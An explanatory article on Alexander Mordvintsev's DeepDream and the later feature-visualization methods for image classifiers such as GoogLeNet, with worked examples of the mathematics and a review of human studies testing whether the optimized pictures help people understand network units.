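# Alexander Mordvintsev: DeepDream, feature visualization and seeing inside neural networks

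## How Mordvintsev came to write DeepDream, and how it works

Alexander Mordvintsev is a researcher and artist at Google in Zurich. In May 2015 he wrote DeepDream, a program that uses a trained image classifier to alter an ordinary photograph in small steps until eyes, dogs and pagodas cover it. The images came out of an attempt to find out what happens between the input and the output of an image network, though most people saw them as psychedelic curiosities. Mordvintsev later helped turn the same procedure into a way of studying a network's individual parts.

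Mordvintsev grew up in St Petersburg and received a master's degree in computer science there in 2010. The historian of science Arthur I. Miller writes in *DeepDream* that he then worked on computer vision at a company that built marine training simulators, and later joined Google's SafeSearch team, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results. Google let its engineers spend a fifth of their time on their own projects. According to Kate Vass Galerie's *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*, he joined in 2014 and used that time to read the main papers on neural networks and experiment with networks that others had trained.

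### One photograph inside GoogLeNet

The released version of DeepDream runs on GoogLeNet, a classifier that a Google team built and used to set a new record in the 2014 ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and programs in the competition sort pictures into 1,000 classes. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network's layout in enough detail to follow a single picture through it.

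GoogLeNet takes in a photograph, say of a beagle, 224 pixels square, as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. It is a convolutional network, which means that each layer applies the same small pattern detectors at every position of its input. The first layer has 64 detectors, each 7 pixels square, and moves them across the photograph two pixels at a time. At every stop, each detector produces one number, its activation, which is large if the patch fits the pattern and zero if it doesn't. The unit that outputs this number at one position is a neuron, and all the neurons that share a detector form a channel. The second layer takes the first layer's output as its input, so its detectors match combinations of the first layer's patterns, and so on through 22 layers.

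The layer labeled "inception 4c" is a little over halfway up the network. It represents the beagle photograph as a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 channels, or 100,352 activations. Suppose one of those channels responds to dogs' muzzles. Most of its 196 neurons will output zero for this photograph, and the few over the beagle's nose will output large numbers. Training adjusts the network's connection strengths (its weights) until the final layer gets the labels right, and this produces the muzzle detector without an engineer designing it.

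Suppose the red value of one pixel is raised by a tiny amount. If the activation of one muzzle neuron goes up by 0.02 for each unit of red, then 0.02 is that value's entry in the gradient. The whole gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each colour value in the photograph, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights while the photographs stay fixed. DeepDream keeps the weights fixed and performs gradient ascent on the image, repeatedly computing the gradient and adding a small multiple of it to the photograph so that the chosen activation rises.

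### What others had already done

None of that was new in 2015. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) started from random noise and adjusted it to maximize the activation of one chosen unit, using networks trained on handwritten digits and on image patches 12 pixels across. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did the same for the class scores of an ImageNet classifier, starting from a blank image. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) started from noise and searched for images that produced the same activations at a given layer as a photograph did, to find out how much of the photograph the layer had kept.

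In each of these methods, the researcher chooses the target beforehand, whether a unit, a class or a set of activations to match. DeepDream instead starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever the layer already responds to in it. A year after their first paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) grouped the methods into one scheme in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, under the names inversion, activation maximization and, for the DeepDream kind, "caricaturization". Their version weights each activation by its strength in the original photograph throughout, whereas DeepDream recalculates the weights at every step, so a shape that first appears at step five gets amplified at step six.

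Miller says the Oxford researchers adjusted the connections between neurons, and that Mordvintsev's great idea was to hold the connections fixed and let the image change. I think the papers contradict this, because Simonyan and colleagues, who were also at Oxford, had described that arrangement in 2013. Mordvintsev does not claim the idea as his own. Talking to the artist Karl Sims in Le Random's *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology* (2025), he called his contribution "quite small" and said he had taken things the research community already knew worked and put them into a form the public could use.

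### The night in May

There are two accounts of how Mordvintsev came to write the program. In Miller's account, he had become obsessed with why convolutional networks work at all and what happens in their hidden layers, the ones between input and output. Early on 18 May 2015 he woke, thought he had heard an intruder, found the terrace door locked, and stood in his living room as the idea came together. Then he wrote the code.

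Mordvintsev himself gave a more mundane account to the art writer Jason Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*. He woke from a nightmare and at two in the morning tried to make a network add detail to a real photograph, a task known as super-resolution. He had had the experiment in mind for some time. He recalled that the network added new details, though "not the ones I expected".

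The two versions are largely compatible, since curiosity about hidden layers explains the months of spare-time work and super-resolution explains what he wrote that night. Kate Vass Galerie's *Alexander Mordvintsev* describes some of the steps in between. Before DeepDream, he had used AlexNet, a network from 2012, to generate a picture for each of 1,000 classes. Those pictures were coarse, and he worked on their fidelity before changing the objective to amplify patterns the network already detected in a particular input image.

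The exact date of the breakthrough is not certain. Miller and the gallery both give 18 May 2015, and the art platform Verse lists an image that Mordvintsev rendered on 18 May 2021 for the sixth anniversary, using the original starting picture and network. But *Custard Apple*, one of the early images that Bailey published, is dated 16 May 2015. Either that caption is wrong or Mordvintsev already had something close to DeepDream running before 18 May.

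Miller and the gallery agree that the first test picture showed a beagle and a kitten, and Miller adds that Mordvintsev fed in only the part with the kitten. The result was an animal with two sets of eyes on its head, another set on its haunches, and bits of dog all over it. He posted it on an internal Google site, and colleagues in California, where it was still afternoon, passed it round. On 18 June, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) showed the method to the public. Two weeks later the same three Google engineers released the code in *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015).

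### The code, step by step

DeepDream's two main functions fit on a page of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a notebook of Python code and commentary that uses the open-source neural-network library Caffe. The official copy is still in Google's *deepdream* repository, which the company made read-only in December 2023.

The user begins by choosing a layer. The default is inception 4c, the layer from the beagle example.

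Then the program needs an objective, a quantity for the changes to the image to maximize. DeepDream uses the total squared size of the layer's activations. Write a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on for the activations, and take half the sum of their squares:

L = ½ (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

The derivative of ½a² is a. So the gradient of L with respect to any activation is simply that activation, and the code for the objective takes one line, which copies the layer's activations into the place where Caffe stores the layer's gradient. The backward pass does the rest. For a colour value x in the photograph it gives

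∂L/∂x = a₁ · ∂a₁/∂x + a₂ · ∂a₂/∂x + …

Each term is the change in x that would raise one neuron's activation, multiplied by how active that neuron already is. A neuron at 4 therefore has four times the weight of a neuron at 1, and a neuron at 0 has none. This is the source of the feedback loop that Mordvintsev and colleagues described with a cloud that looks slightly like a bird. The faint resemblance produces small activations in whichever neurons respond to birds. One step makes the cloud a little more birdlike, those activations grow, and at the next step they count for more. (The commentary in the notebook gives the objective as the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. Its gradient has the same direction and a different length, and the length drops out below.)

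Before each step, the code shifts the whole picture by a random distance, up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, and wraps pixels pushed off one edge around to the opposite edge. It reverses the shift after the step. The neurons at inception 4c form a grid with points 16 pixels apart, so without the shift the same pixels would land on the same grid points every time. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who credit this trick to the June post, explain that it counteracts the heavy shrinking of the image in a network's early layers. They adopted it and generally got crisper pictures.

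Gradients can be large at one layer and tiny at another, so a fixed multiple of the gradient would be useless as a step. The code divides the gradient by its mean absolute value and multiplies the result by 1.5. Each step then changes the colour values by an average of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, whichever layer the user has chosen, though some values change much more and many barely change. The code clips any value that would fall outside this scale to 0 or 255.

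Finally, DeepDream works at several scales, because a neuron at a given layer covers a patch of fixed size in pixels and can only produce small motifs on a full-size photograph. It starts on a reduced copy and works up. The notebook's example is a photograph of a cloudy sky, 575 pixels high and 1,024 wide. The default settings use four scales (called octaves in the code), each 1.4 times the size of the one before, with ten steps at each.

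| Scale | Size of the photograph | Grid of positions at inception 4c (approximate) | Later enlargement of what appears here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 × 373 | 13 × 23 | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 294 × 522 | 18 × 32 | 2 times |
| 3 | 411 × 731 | 25 × 45 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 575 × 1,024 | 36 × 64 | none |

So a dog's head 100 pixels wide at the first scale is about 270 pixels wide in the finished picture, with smaller heads from the later scales appearing in and around it, which gives the images their fractal look. Ten steps of 1.5 can move the average colour value by at most 15 at any one scale, and the whole run takes only forty steps.

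Between scales, the code subtracts the photograph from the altered picture, enlarges only the difference, and adds it to the next larger copy of the photograph. The clouds stay as sharp as the original allows while the additions grow. The variable that holds this difference is called "detail", which fits a program that began as an attempt to add detail to a photograph.

The notebook ends with a loop that enlarges the finished picture by about five per cent and feeds it back in, a hundred times. After a while the original picture of the sky no longer matters, and random noise works equally well as a start. Certain patterns keep returning. A later version of the notebook, also titled *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, lets the user reduce this repetition by supplying a second picture as a guide, such as one of flowers. The program then increases the match between the two pictures' activations instead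 of the total squared size of the activations.

### What came out, and what it is evidence of

The result depends on the choice of layer. Low layers cover the photograph with strokes and ornament-like patterns, which Mordvintsev and colleagues attribute to those layers' sensitivity to edges and their directions. Higher layers produce complex shapes and whole objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi found a similar progression when they used a different ImageNet classifier, VGG-M, on a photograph of a fox. The first layers only saturated the colours, the second brought out long straight structures, the fourth round ones and the fifth the fox's head. Later layers added extra fox heads to the background. Two research groups found this pattern in two different networks, which gives fairly solid support to the qualitative claim that the layers of such networks build up from simple patterns to complicated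 ones.

The dumbbells are the best-known finding from the June post. They come from the older method, which starts from noise and changes the image to raise one class score, here "dumbbell", while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in real photographs. Dumbbells appeared, and every one had a muscular arm attached. This is good evidence that, for that network, arm-like pixels raise the dumbbell score. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that maybe the network had never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They didn't report a count of the training photographs, or a test of whether the network would still recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor. It might well have recognized one, because a picture that drives a score as high as possible can include things the network doesn't need for recognition.

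In DeepDream images, dogs appear in clouds, in faces and on the haunches of cats. Mordvintsev told Bailey that this happens because about 120 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds (Miller counts 118). Some of these breeds are very hard to tell apart. Szegedy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of the ImageNet competition with a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog, which look nearly identical but belong to separate classes. A network that has to distinguish so many breeds will devote many of its channels to muzzles, ears and fur, and in DeepDream all of those channels add to the same sum.

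Something close to a controlled test supports this explanation. Some of the pictures in the June post came from a similar network, a GoogLeNet trained on Places, MIT's collection of scene photographs, and with it the same algorithm produced buildings and landscapes. The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that a network he had trained on album covers, with "skull" among its categories, tended to turn any face into a skull. The dogs therefore reflect the training collection far more than the sky in which they appear. The starting photograph does have some influence, since horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

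Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed that pictures made with these techniques help researchers to understand how networks carry out difficult classification tasks, to improve network architectures and to check what a network has learned in training. They also wondered whether artists might take up the method, and artists did within weeks. The post uses the dumbbells to demonstrate checking what a network has learned, but it gives no example of anyone using the pictures to improve an architecture.

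DeepDream's objective also makes it harder to use for understanding a network. On the full-size sky photograph, inception 4c has about 1.2 million neurons in 512 channels, and DeepDream raises the sum of all their squared activations at once. An eye that appears in a cloud could come from a channel that responds to eyes. It could equally come from several channels that respond to dark discs, fur and curved edges and happen to overlap at that spot. The picture is the same either way. A feature's absence from the picture doesn't prove anything either, since a neuron with no activation at the start adds nothing to the gradient and may never affect the picture.

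The obvious remedy is to replace the sum with the activation of a single neuron or channel, and the notebook suggests that readers try such objectives. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this with the convolutional layers of VGG-M, using the first few channels of each layer to avoid choosing only the attractive ones. Some of the patterns resembled objects or parts of objects, but most were hard to name. The researchers suspected that activations may be meaningful only in combination.

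## Making a picture of a single feature

In 2016 Mordvintsev released another notebook, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, most of which doesn't use a photograph. The program starts from a grey image with a little noise, picks one channel of GoogLeNet, and performs gradient ascent on the image for twenty steps to raise that channel's average activation. It measures the activation before the network replaces negative values with zero, so a channel that would output only zeros for the grey image still has a gradient, unlike in DeepDream.

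A year later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) turned this into a general procedure in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill. They use "feature visualization" to mean making an image by optimization to show what a part of a network responds to. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) extended the procedure to transparent pictures and 3D objects in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, also in Distill.

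A simpler way to find out what a channel responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the channel most, called its dataset examples. But photographs that activate a muzzle detector also contain ears, fur and lawns, and the photographs alone don't show which of these things caused the activation. An optimized image should contain only what raised the activation.

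### Choosing what to maximize

| Objective | Quantity to raise | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position | A feature at one place in the image |
| Channel | One channel's activations at all positions | A feature, repeated across the image |
| Layer | The squared activations of all channels (DeepDream) | A layer as a whole |
| Class score | The score for one class before the softmax | An example of a class |
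| Class probability | The probability of one class after the softmax | An example of a class, in competition with the others |

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel objective for most of their pictures. They published one for every channel in GoogLeNet, so readers don't have to rely on a selection of attractive ones. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced their article, describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns, parts and objects.

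GoogLeNet computes a score, or logit, for each class. Its last operation, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a network has three classes and gives each a score of 2, so each has a probability of one third. If the optimizer leaves the first score at 2 and pushes the other two down to −3, the first probability rises to 99 per cent, although the image contains no more evidence for that class than before.

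This is the usual explanation for why the scores give better-looking pictures than the probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who also got better pictures from the scores, considered another explanation, that the softmax is simply hard to optimize through. They tried an equivalent formula that normally makes such problems easier, but it didn't seem to help, which slightly supports the usual explanation.

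### Noise, and how to suppress it

Plain gradient ascent on the pixels doesn't work well with any single-feature objective. It produces fine, high-contrast speckle that activates the network strongly but means nothing to a person. Tuning the step size doesn't fix this. After a long run, some of the real feature shows through, but the speckle still dominates. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate the speckle to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that a person wouldn't notice but that make a network mislabel them.

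The noise probably comes partly from how the network shrinks the image. GoogLeNet's first layer is a strided convolution, which moves its 7-pixel-wide detectors two pixels at a time. Along one row, pixels are covered alternately by four and three positions of the detector. In two dimensions, the counts are 16, 12 and 9. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the positions that cover it, so neighbouring pixels get systematically different gradients, in a fine checkerboard. Pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each small patch, have a similar effect because only the position of that activation gets any gradient. The article says the noise isn't fully understood, and these grids may not account for all of it.

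Researchers have used regularization, a constraint or penalty, to keep the optimized image from filling with noise. One family of methods penalizes high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel. The program either subtracts a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image a little at every step. Both methods also weaken real edges, because those are rapid changes too. Mike Tyka, who had worked on DeepDream, reduced this problem somewhat by using a filter that smooths flat areas and preserves edges.

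Another family of methods randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small amount before each step. DeepDream already used random shifts. Speckle that depends on exact alignment with the positions where the detectors are applied loses its effect when it moves by one pixel, but an eye remains recognizable.

The strongest methods use a learned prior, typically a second network trained on real photographs to generate images. The optimizer can then choose only among images that this generator can produce. The results are the most photorealistic, but it becomes unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. Bladon and Bent (2026) avoided learned priors for this reason in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. They made pictures for a model that predicts brain activity, and a face produced with a generator might have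 reflected the generator's training rather than what the model had learned.

All these methods trade one kind of error for another. Without regularization, the image comes entirely from the network under study, but it resembles nothing the network encounters in use. The strongest possible regularization would allow only real photographs, which would bring back the misleading correlations found in dataset examples.

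Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this trade-off into a formula. Let p(x) be the probability of x as a natural image and s(x) the activation it causes. Among all ways of drawing images that reach a given average activation, the one that departs least from natural images draws x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(β·s(x))

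With β at 0, this gives ordinary photographs. With β at 1, if one image's activation is higher than another's by 2, its relative probability is multiplied by about seven. Larger values give more weight to strong activation and less to naturalness. The formula doesn't determine β, so someone still has to decide how natural the pictures should be. Zhou and colleagues also need a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to stand in for p(x), so their method is open to the same objection as other learned priors.

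### Changing the coordinates

Blurring the image reduces noise by holding back the high frequencies until the low ones catch up, but this takes many steps. In his 2016 notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, Mordvintsev suggested that one could "just boost lower frequencies of the gradient instead". His program repeatedly blurs and shrinks the gradient, storing what each blur removes. This splits the gradient into a stack of bands called a Laplacian pyramid, from the finest detail to the broadest patches of colour. The program scales every band to the same strength, adds the bands back together and uses the result to update the image. Ten such steps at each of three image sizes give a smooth picture within seconds.

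Olah recognized this as a form of preconditioning, which means rewriting an optimization problem in different coordinates so that the optimizer finds a good solution more easily. For example, a two-pixel image can be described by the sum of its pixels, which represents overall brightness, and their difference, which represents fine detail. If the gradient is 1 for the sum and 5 for the difference, a plain step changes the sum by 1 and the difference by 5, so it mainly adds contrast between the two pixels.

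The optimizer can instead control a new number v, with the difference computed as 0.1 × v. Raising v by 1 raises the difference by only 0.1, so the gradient for v is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A step changes v by 0.5 and the difference by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while the sum changes by 1. The best image is still the same. If its difference is 20, the optimizer has to move v to 200, which is possible but slow.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did the same with full-size images. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from ones that span the whole picture to ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The optimizer changes the strengths of these waves, and the program multiplies each strength by a fixed factor, large for long waves and small for short ones, then adds the waves up to get the pixels. Red, green and blue values in photographs also tend to rise and fall together, so the three researchers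 measured these correlations in the training photographs and had the optimizer work on three uncorrelated mixtures of the colours. An image's parameterization is the set of numbers that the optimizer changes and from which the program computes the image.

Their published recipe takes 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each number to its recent gradients, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program applies these transformations in order:

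1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't determine whether the change of coordinates only saves time or also leads to different pictures. If the objective had a single peak, gradient ascent would eventually reach it in either set of coordinates. Real objectives have many peaks, and the coordinates affect which one the optimizer climbs. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving with exponentially more steps, so it may just be slow. But the new coordinates seemed to reduce the speckle even with all other regularization switched off. The question hardly matters in practice, because anyone who stops after 2,560 steps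 gets a picture that depends on the coordinates.

The recipe works well on GoogLeNet but much less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tried it on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. Their pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. They report that adding transformations, however many, doesn't remove this excess, which they didn't see in the older VGG network. Their own method holds the strength of every wave at its average in real photographs and lets the optimizer change only the phase, which determines where the crests fall.

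Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, made class pictures with the 2017 method and had the same network classify them. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, put only 21.3 per cent in the intended class. This can happen because the objective raises the intended class's score without holding down the other 999. With their own method, which matches the activations to those of real photographs, the figure was 99.9 per cent. However, using real photographs as a reference also brings their method much closer to dataset examples.

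Researchers still use the Fourier coordinates. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies them to a network for images of neurons, and Bladon and Bent combined them with decorrelated colours in a run of 3,000 steps. Their picture for the brain's face area had a predicted response of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face. So even a recognizable picture can be far more extreme than any photograph, and a poor guide to the typical case.

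### Several pictures of one channel

Optimization that starts from noise usually produces one kind of image, even when a channel responds to several. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune addressed this by varying the starting image. For a class such as "grocery store", they sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each, and started optimizing from each average. One average led to rows of produce and another to a shopfront.

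Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found a method that needs no photographs. The program makes several pictures at once and adds to the objective a diversity term, which is higher the more the pictures differ. To compute this term, the program takes two channels of a layer for one picture, multiplies their activations at each position, and adds up the products. Doing this for every pair of channels gives a table, the Gram matrix, which records which patterns occur together but not where, so moving the same eye to another corner doesn't count as a difference. The program then treats each picture's table as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of every two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The diversity term is minus the sum of these similarities.

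Channel 143 of the layer mixed4a (their name for inception 4a) shows why the diversity term is useful. The ordinary picture has eyes and edges that curve downwards, and someone who saw only that would conclude that the channel responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but they all show fur. The dataset examples are broadly consistent with a response to fur, and they include a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur.

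The diversity term can also mislead. It sometimes makes the pictures differ by adding unrelated details, such as eyes, and it doesn't necessarily divide things as a person would. For a channel in mixed5a that responds to balls, the pictures showed several types of ball but didn't cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

The pictures for channel 55 of mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. No obvious category contains both foxes and car bodies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. A high activation in channel 55 isn't enough to determine whether a photograph contains a cat or a car. GoogLeNet can distinguish the two, so the information must lie in channel 55 together with other channels.

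In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that the channel responds to cats and cars separately rather than to some subtle property they share, because the pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, but no blend of them. They called a unit that responds to several unrelated things a polysemantic neuron, and pointed out that such neurons quickly complicate an explanation. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, one connection has to account for 25 relationships.

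Nguyen and colleagues had already reported that neurons at every level respond to several types of image, and more so in higher layers. But many of their examples are varieties of one thing, such as red and green peppers, or share an ImageNet label, like the produce and the shopfront. The cats and cars that channel 55 responds to have no label in common.

If single neurons are the wrong units, combinations of them might be better. The activations of a layer's 512 channels at one position define a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each channel is one axis of this space, and a weighted combination of channels is a direction. Researchers can optimize an image for any direction, and Mordvintsev and his coauthors reported in 2017 that random directions often look interpretable, though less often than the axes. They picked the published examples by hand. They also added a channel for black-and-white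 images to one for mosaics and got a black-and-white mosaic. But they admitted they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, a problem that researchers later tried to solve with sparse autoencoders.

### Aligned frames and transparent pictures

To see how two channels interact, one can make a series of pictures whose objective shifts gradually from the first channel to the second, for example from artistic patterns to lizard eyes. But each optimization starts from different noise, so an eye at the top left of one frame can appear at the bottom right of the next. These changes in layout hide the small changes the series is meant to show.

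Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues solved this by giving the frames some numbers in common. They compute frame i as

frame i = σ(unique part i + shared part)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The shared part usually has a lower resolution, so it fixes the rough layout, and the unique parts supply what differs between frames.

Their toy example has two numbers, x and y, each adjusted to minimize (z² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1. If x starts at 0.3 and y at −0.1, the gradient pulls x up with a strength of about 1.1 and y down with about 0.4. When the two are independent, they end at 1 and −1, unaligned. A shared number added to both is pulled by the sum of the two, about 0.7 upwards, which outweighs the downward pull of 0.4 on y. So y also moves up, crosses zero and ends at 1 with x. The objective is the same, but more starting points now lead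 to an aligned result. The published frames were also made with a penalty on differences between neighbours, so their alignment isn't due to the shared part alone.

Transparency addresses a weakness of the neuron objective. The optimizer fills the whole image, and a viewer can't tell which areas affect the neuron strongly and which hardly matter. (With the channel objective this doesn't arise, since copies of the feature cover everything.) Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues gave each pixel an opacity α between 0 and 1, which the optimizer changes along with the colours, and placed the picture on a background before passing it to the network:

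network input = α · picture + (1 − α) · background

The background is new random noise at every step, so the optimizer can make a pixel transparent without hurting the result only where the content makes little difference. If the background were always black, the optimizer could also use transparency to produce black areas of the image.

Left alone, the optimizer would make everything opaque to keep full control of the input. They therefore changed the objective to

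new objective = old objective · (1 − average α)

If the activation is 10 and the average opacity is 0.5, the objective is 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5. Suppose making a patch of background transparent lowers the opacity to 0.3 and the activation only to 9.5. The objective then rises to 9.5 × 0.7 = 6.65. If making the central eye transparent instead lowers the opacity to 0.4 and the activation to 4, the objective falls to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The optimization therefore removes the background and keeps the eye.

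The activation thus depends mostly on the part of the picture that remains opaque. The boundary of that part depends on the penalty on opacity as well as on the network, and an area with a slight influence may vanish. Fel and colleagues later got a similar map without the additional optimization by averaging the size of each pixel's gradient over the whole run, and Görgün and colleagues do much the same.

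The 2018 article also describes parameterizations of more interest to artists. In one, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and the optimizer changes that network's weights. The images can have any resolution and look a little like paintings made with light. In another, the optimizer changes the texture of a 3D model. At every step the program renders the model from a random angle, and the gradient passes back through the rendering to the texture. This avoids visible seams.

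Both articles list each contributor's role. Mordvintsev discovered the effect of normalizing the gradient's frequencies and worked out the 2017 image parameterizations with Olah. He also introduced the diversity term, which Olah refined. All the experiments in *Feature Visualization* built on Mordvintsev's code, which he, Olah and Schubert developed into Lucid, the open-source library released with the article. Olah drafted most of the text and explored the interpolation between neurons. For *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev developed the transparency method, the images computed by a small network and the 3D textures, and Olah developed the shared parameterization. Nicola Pezzotti wrote the first draft and refined the final versions with Schubert.

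## Checking whether a picture can be believed

An optimized picture is guaranteed only to activate its channel strongly, but people who look at such pictures usually want to know how the channel behaves on photographs. For three years after *Feature Visualization* appeared, nobody had measured whether the pictures help people understand this behavior for channels inside a network.

### Whether people can predict a channel's response

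*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a guessing task. Participants saw nine pictures with very high activation for a GoogLeNet channel on one side of a screen and nine with very low activation on the other. Between them were two photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and participants had to pick the one with high activation. In some rounds the surrounding pictures were made with the 2017 method, in some they were dataset examples, and in some there were none.

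Ten people who knew convolutional networks did this for 45 channels. They were right 82 per cent of the time with optimized pictures, 92 per cent with photographs from the dataset, and close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing with neither. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and didn't expect them to win. In a second experiment with the same layout and 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72 per cent accuracy for optimized pictures and 91 per cent for photographs. When people saw only a single strongly activating picture, accuracy was about 65 per cent for optimized pictures and 73 per cent for photographs.

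Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that the researchers had picked because they looked interpretable were at most slightly easier than random ones, so the examples chosen for publication don't seem to be a misleading sample. But Borowski and colleagues admit that they often couldn't see how participants reached the right answer.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the questions are about photographs. The researchers reasonably reply that photographs are what the network has to deal with. Another weakness of the task is that a participant who has seen only dogs on lawns can correctly pick the dog on a lawn without knowing what caused the activation. Optimized pictures were supposed to show that cause.

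Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a test of whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a channel to activate, a question that reviewers and audiences had raised (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel, covered part of it with a plain patch 90 pixels square, and measured the activation for every position of the patch. Participants saw two copies of the photograph, one with the patch where it lowered the activation most and one with the patch where it lowered it least, and had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that the channel responds to muzzles should choose the copy in which the muzzle is still visible.

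The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed 50 in each of five groups. Those who saw no pictures beforehand were right 60 per cent of the time, and those who saw optimized pictures 67 per cent. Each person answered 18 main questions, so seeing the pictures added roughly one correct answer. Those who saw dataset examples did about as well, at 66 to 67 per cent. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, which takes no knowledge of the channel, gives 63 per cent. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

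The expected advantage of optimized pictures over photographs didn't appear. Part of the reason may be the size of the patch, which covers about a sixth of GoogLeNet's 224-pixel input image. A patch that large often hides an eye along with much of the face, and then knowing which of the two matters doesn't improve a person's score. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit the test's precision.

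One of the five groups saw four optimized pictures and five dataset examples together, but scored no higher on the prediction task than people who saw only one kind. Olah and his coauthors had suggested looking at both, and defenders of the pictures can argue that nobody should use them alone. Comparing the two can still correct a wrong first impression, as it did with the fur channel.

GoogLeNet is also a small network by later standards. A larger one might have enough units for each feature to have its own, which would make the units easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with more than 1,900 people, 767 units and nine networks. The smallest network was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on 400 million images instead of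 ImageNet's one million. Participants again chose between two photographs, as in the original task.

With dataset examples, people scored around 80 per cent for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Dataset examples helped people more than optimized pictures did in every network for which the researchers tested both. They made no optimized pictures for vision transformers because they found no method they trusted. Optimized pictures were noticeably more helpful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary counterpart, though dataset examples were still much better. The improvement fits the suspicion that speckle and adversarial examples are related.

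Zimmermann and colleagues then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy dropped sharply with dataset examples and fell almost to chance with optimized pictures. This is a weakness of both kinds of explanation, since people who have seen what activates a unit most can apparently say little about photographs only a bit less extreme.

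### Better pictures

These three studies, from 2020 to 2023, tested the 2017 recipe or close variants of it, so better pictures might still help more. Fel and colleagues' method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), changes only the phase of an image's waves. They chose the phase because people recognize objects mainly by it. Changing only the phase also halves the number of values the optimizer has to change.

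In September 2023, 174 people took the patch test for the class scores of three networks. People who saw MACO pictures did significantly better than people who saw pictures from the 2017 recipe, whose results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no pictures. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks, whichever pictures people saw. The result shows that MACO improves on the 2017 recipe for newer networks, but it doesn't show whether MACO beats photographs, because no group saw dataset examples.

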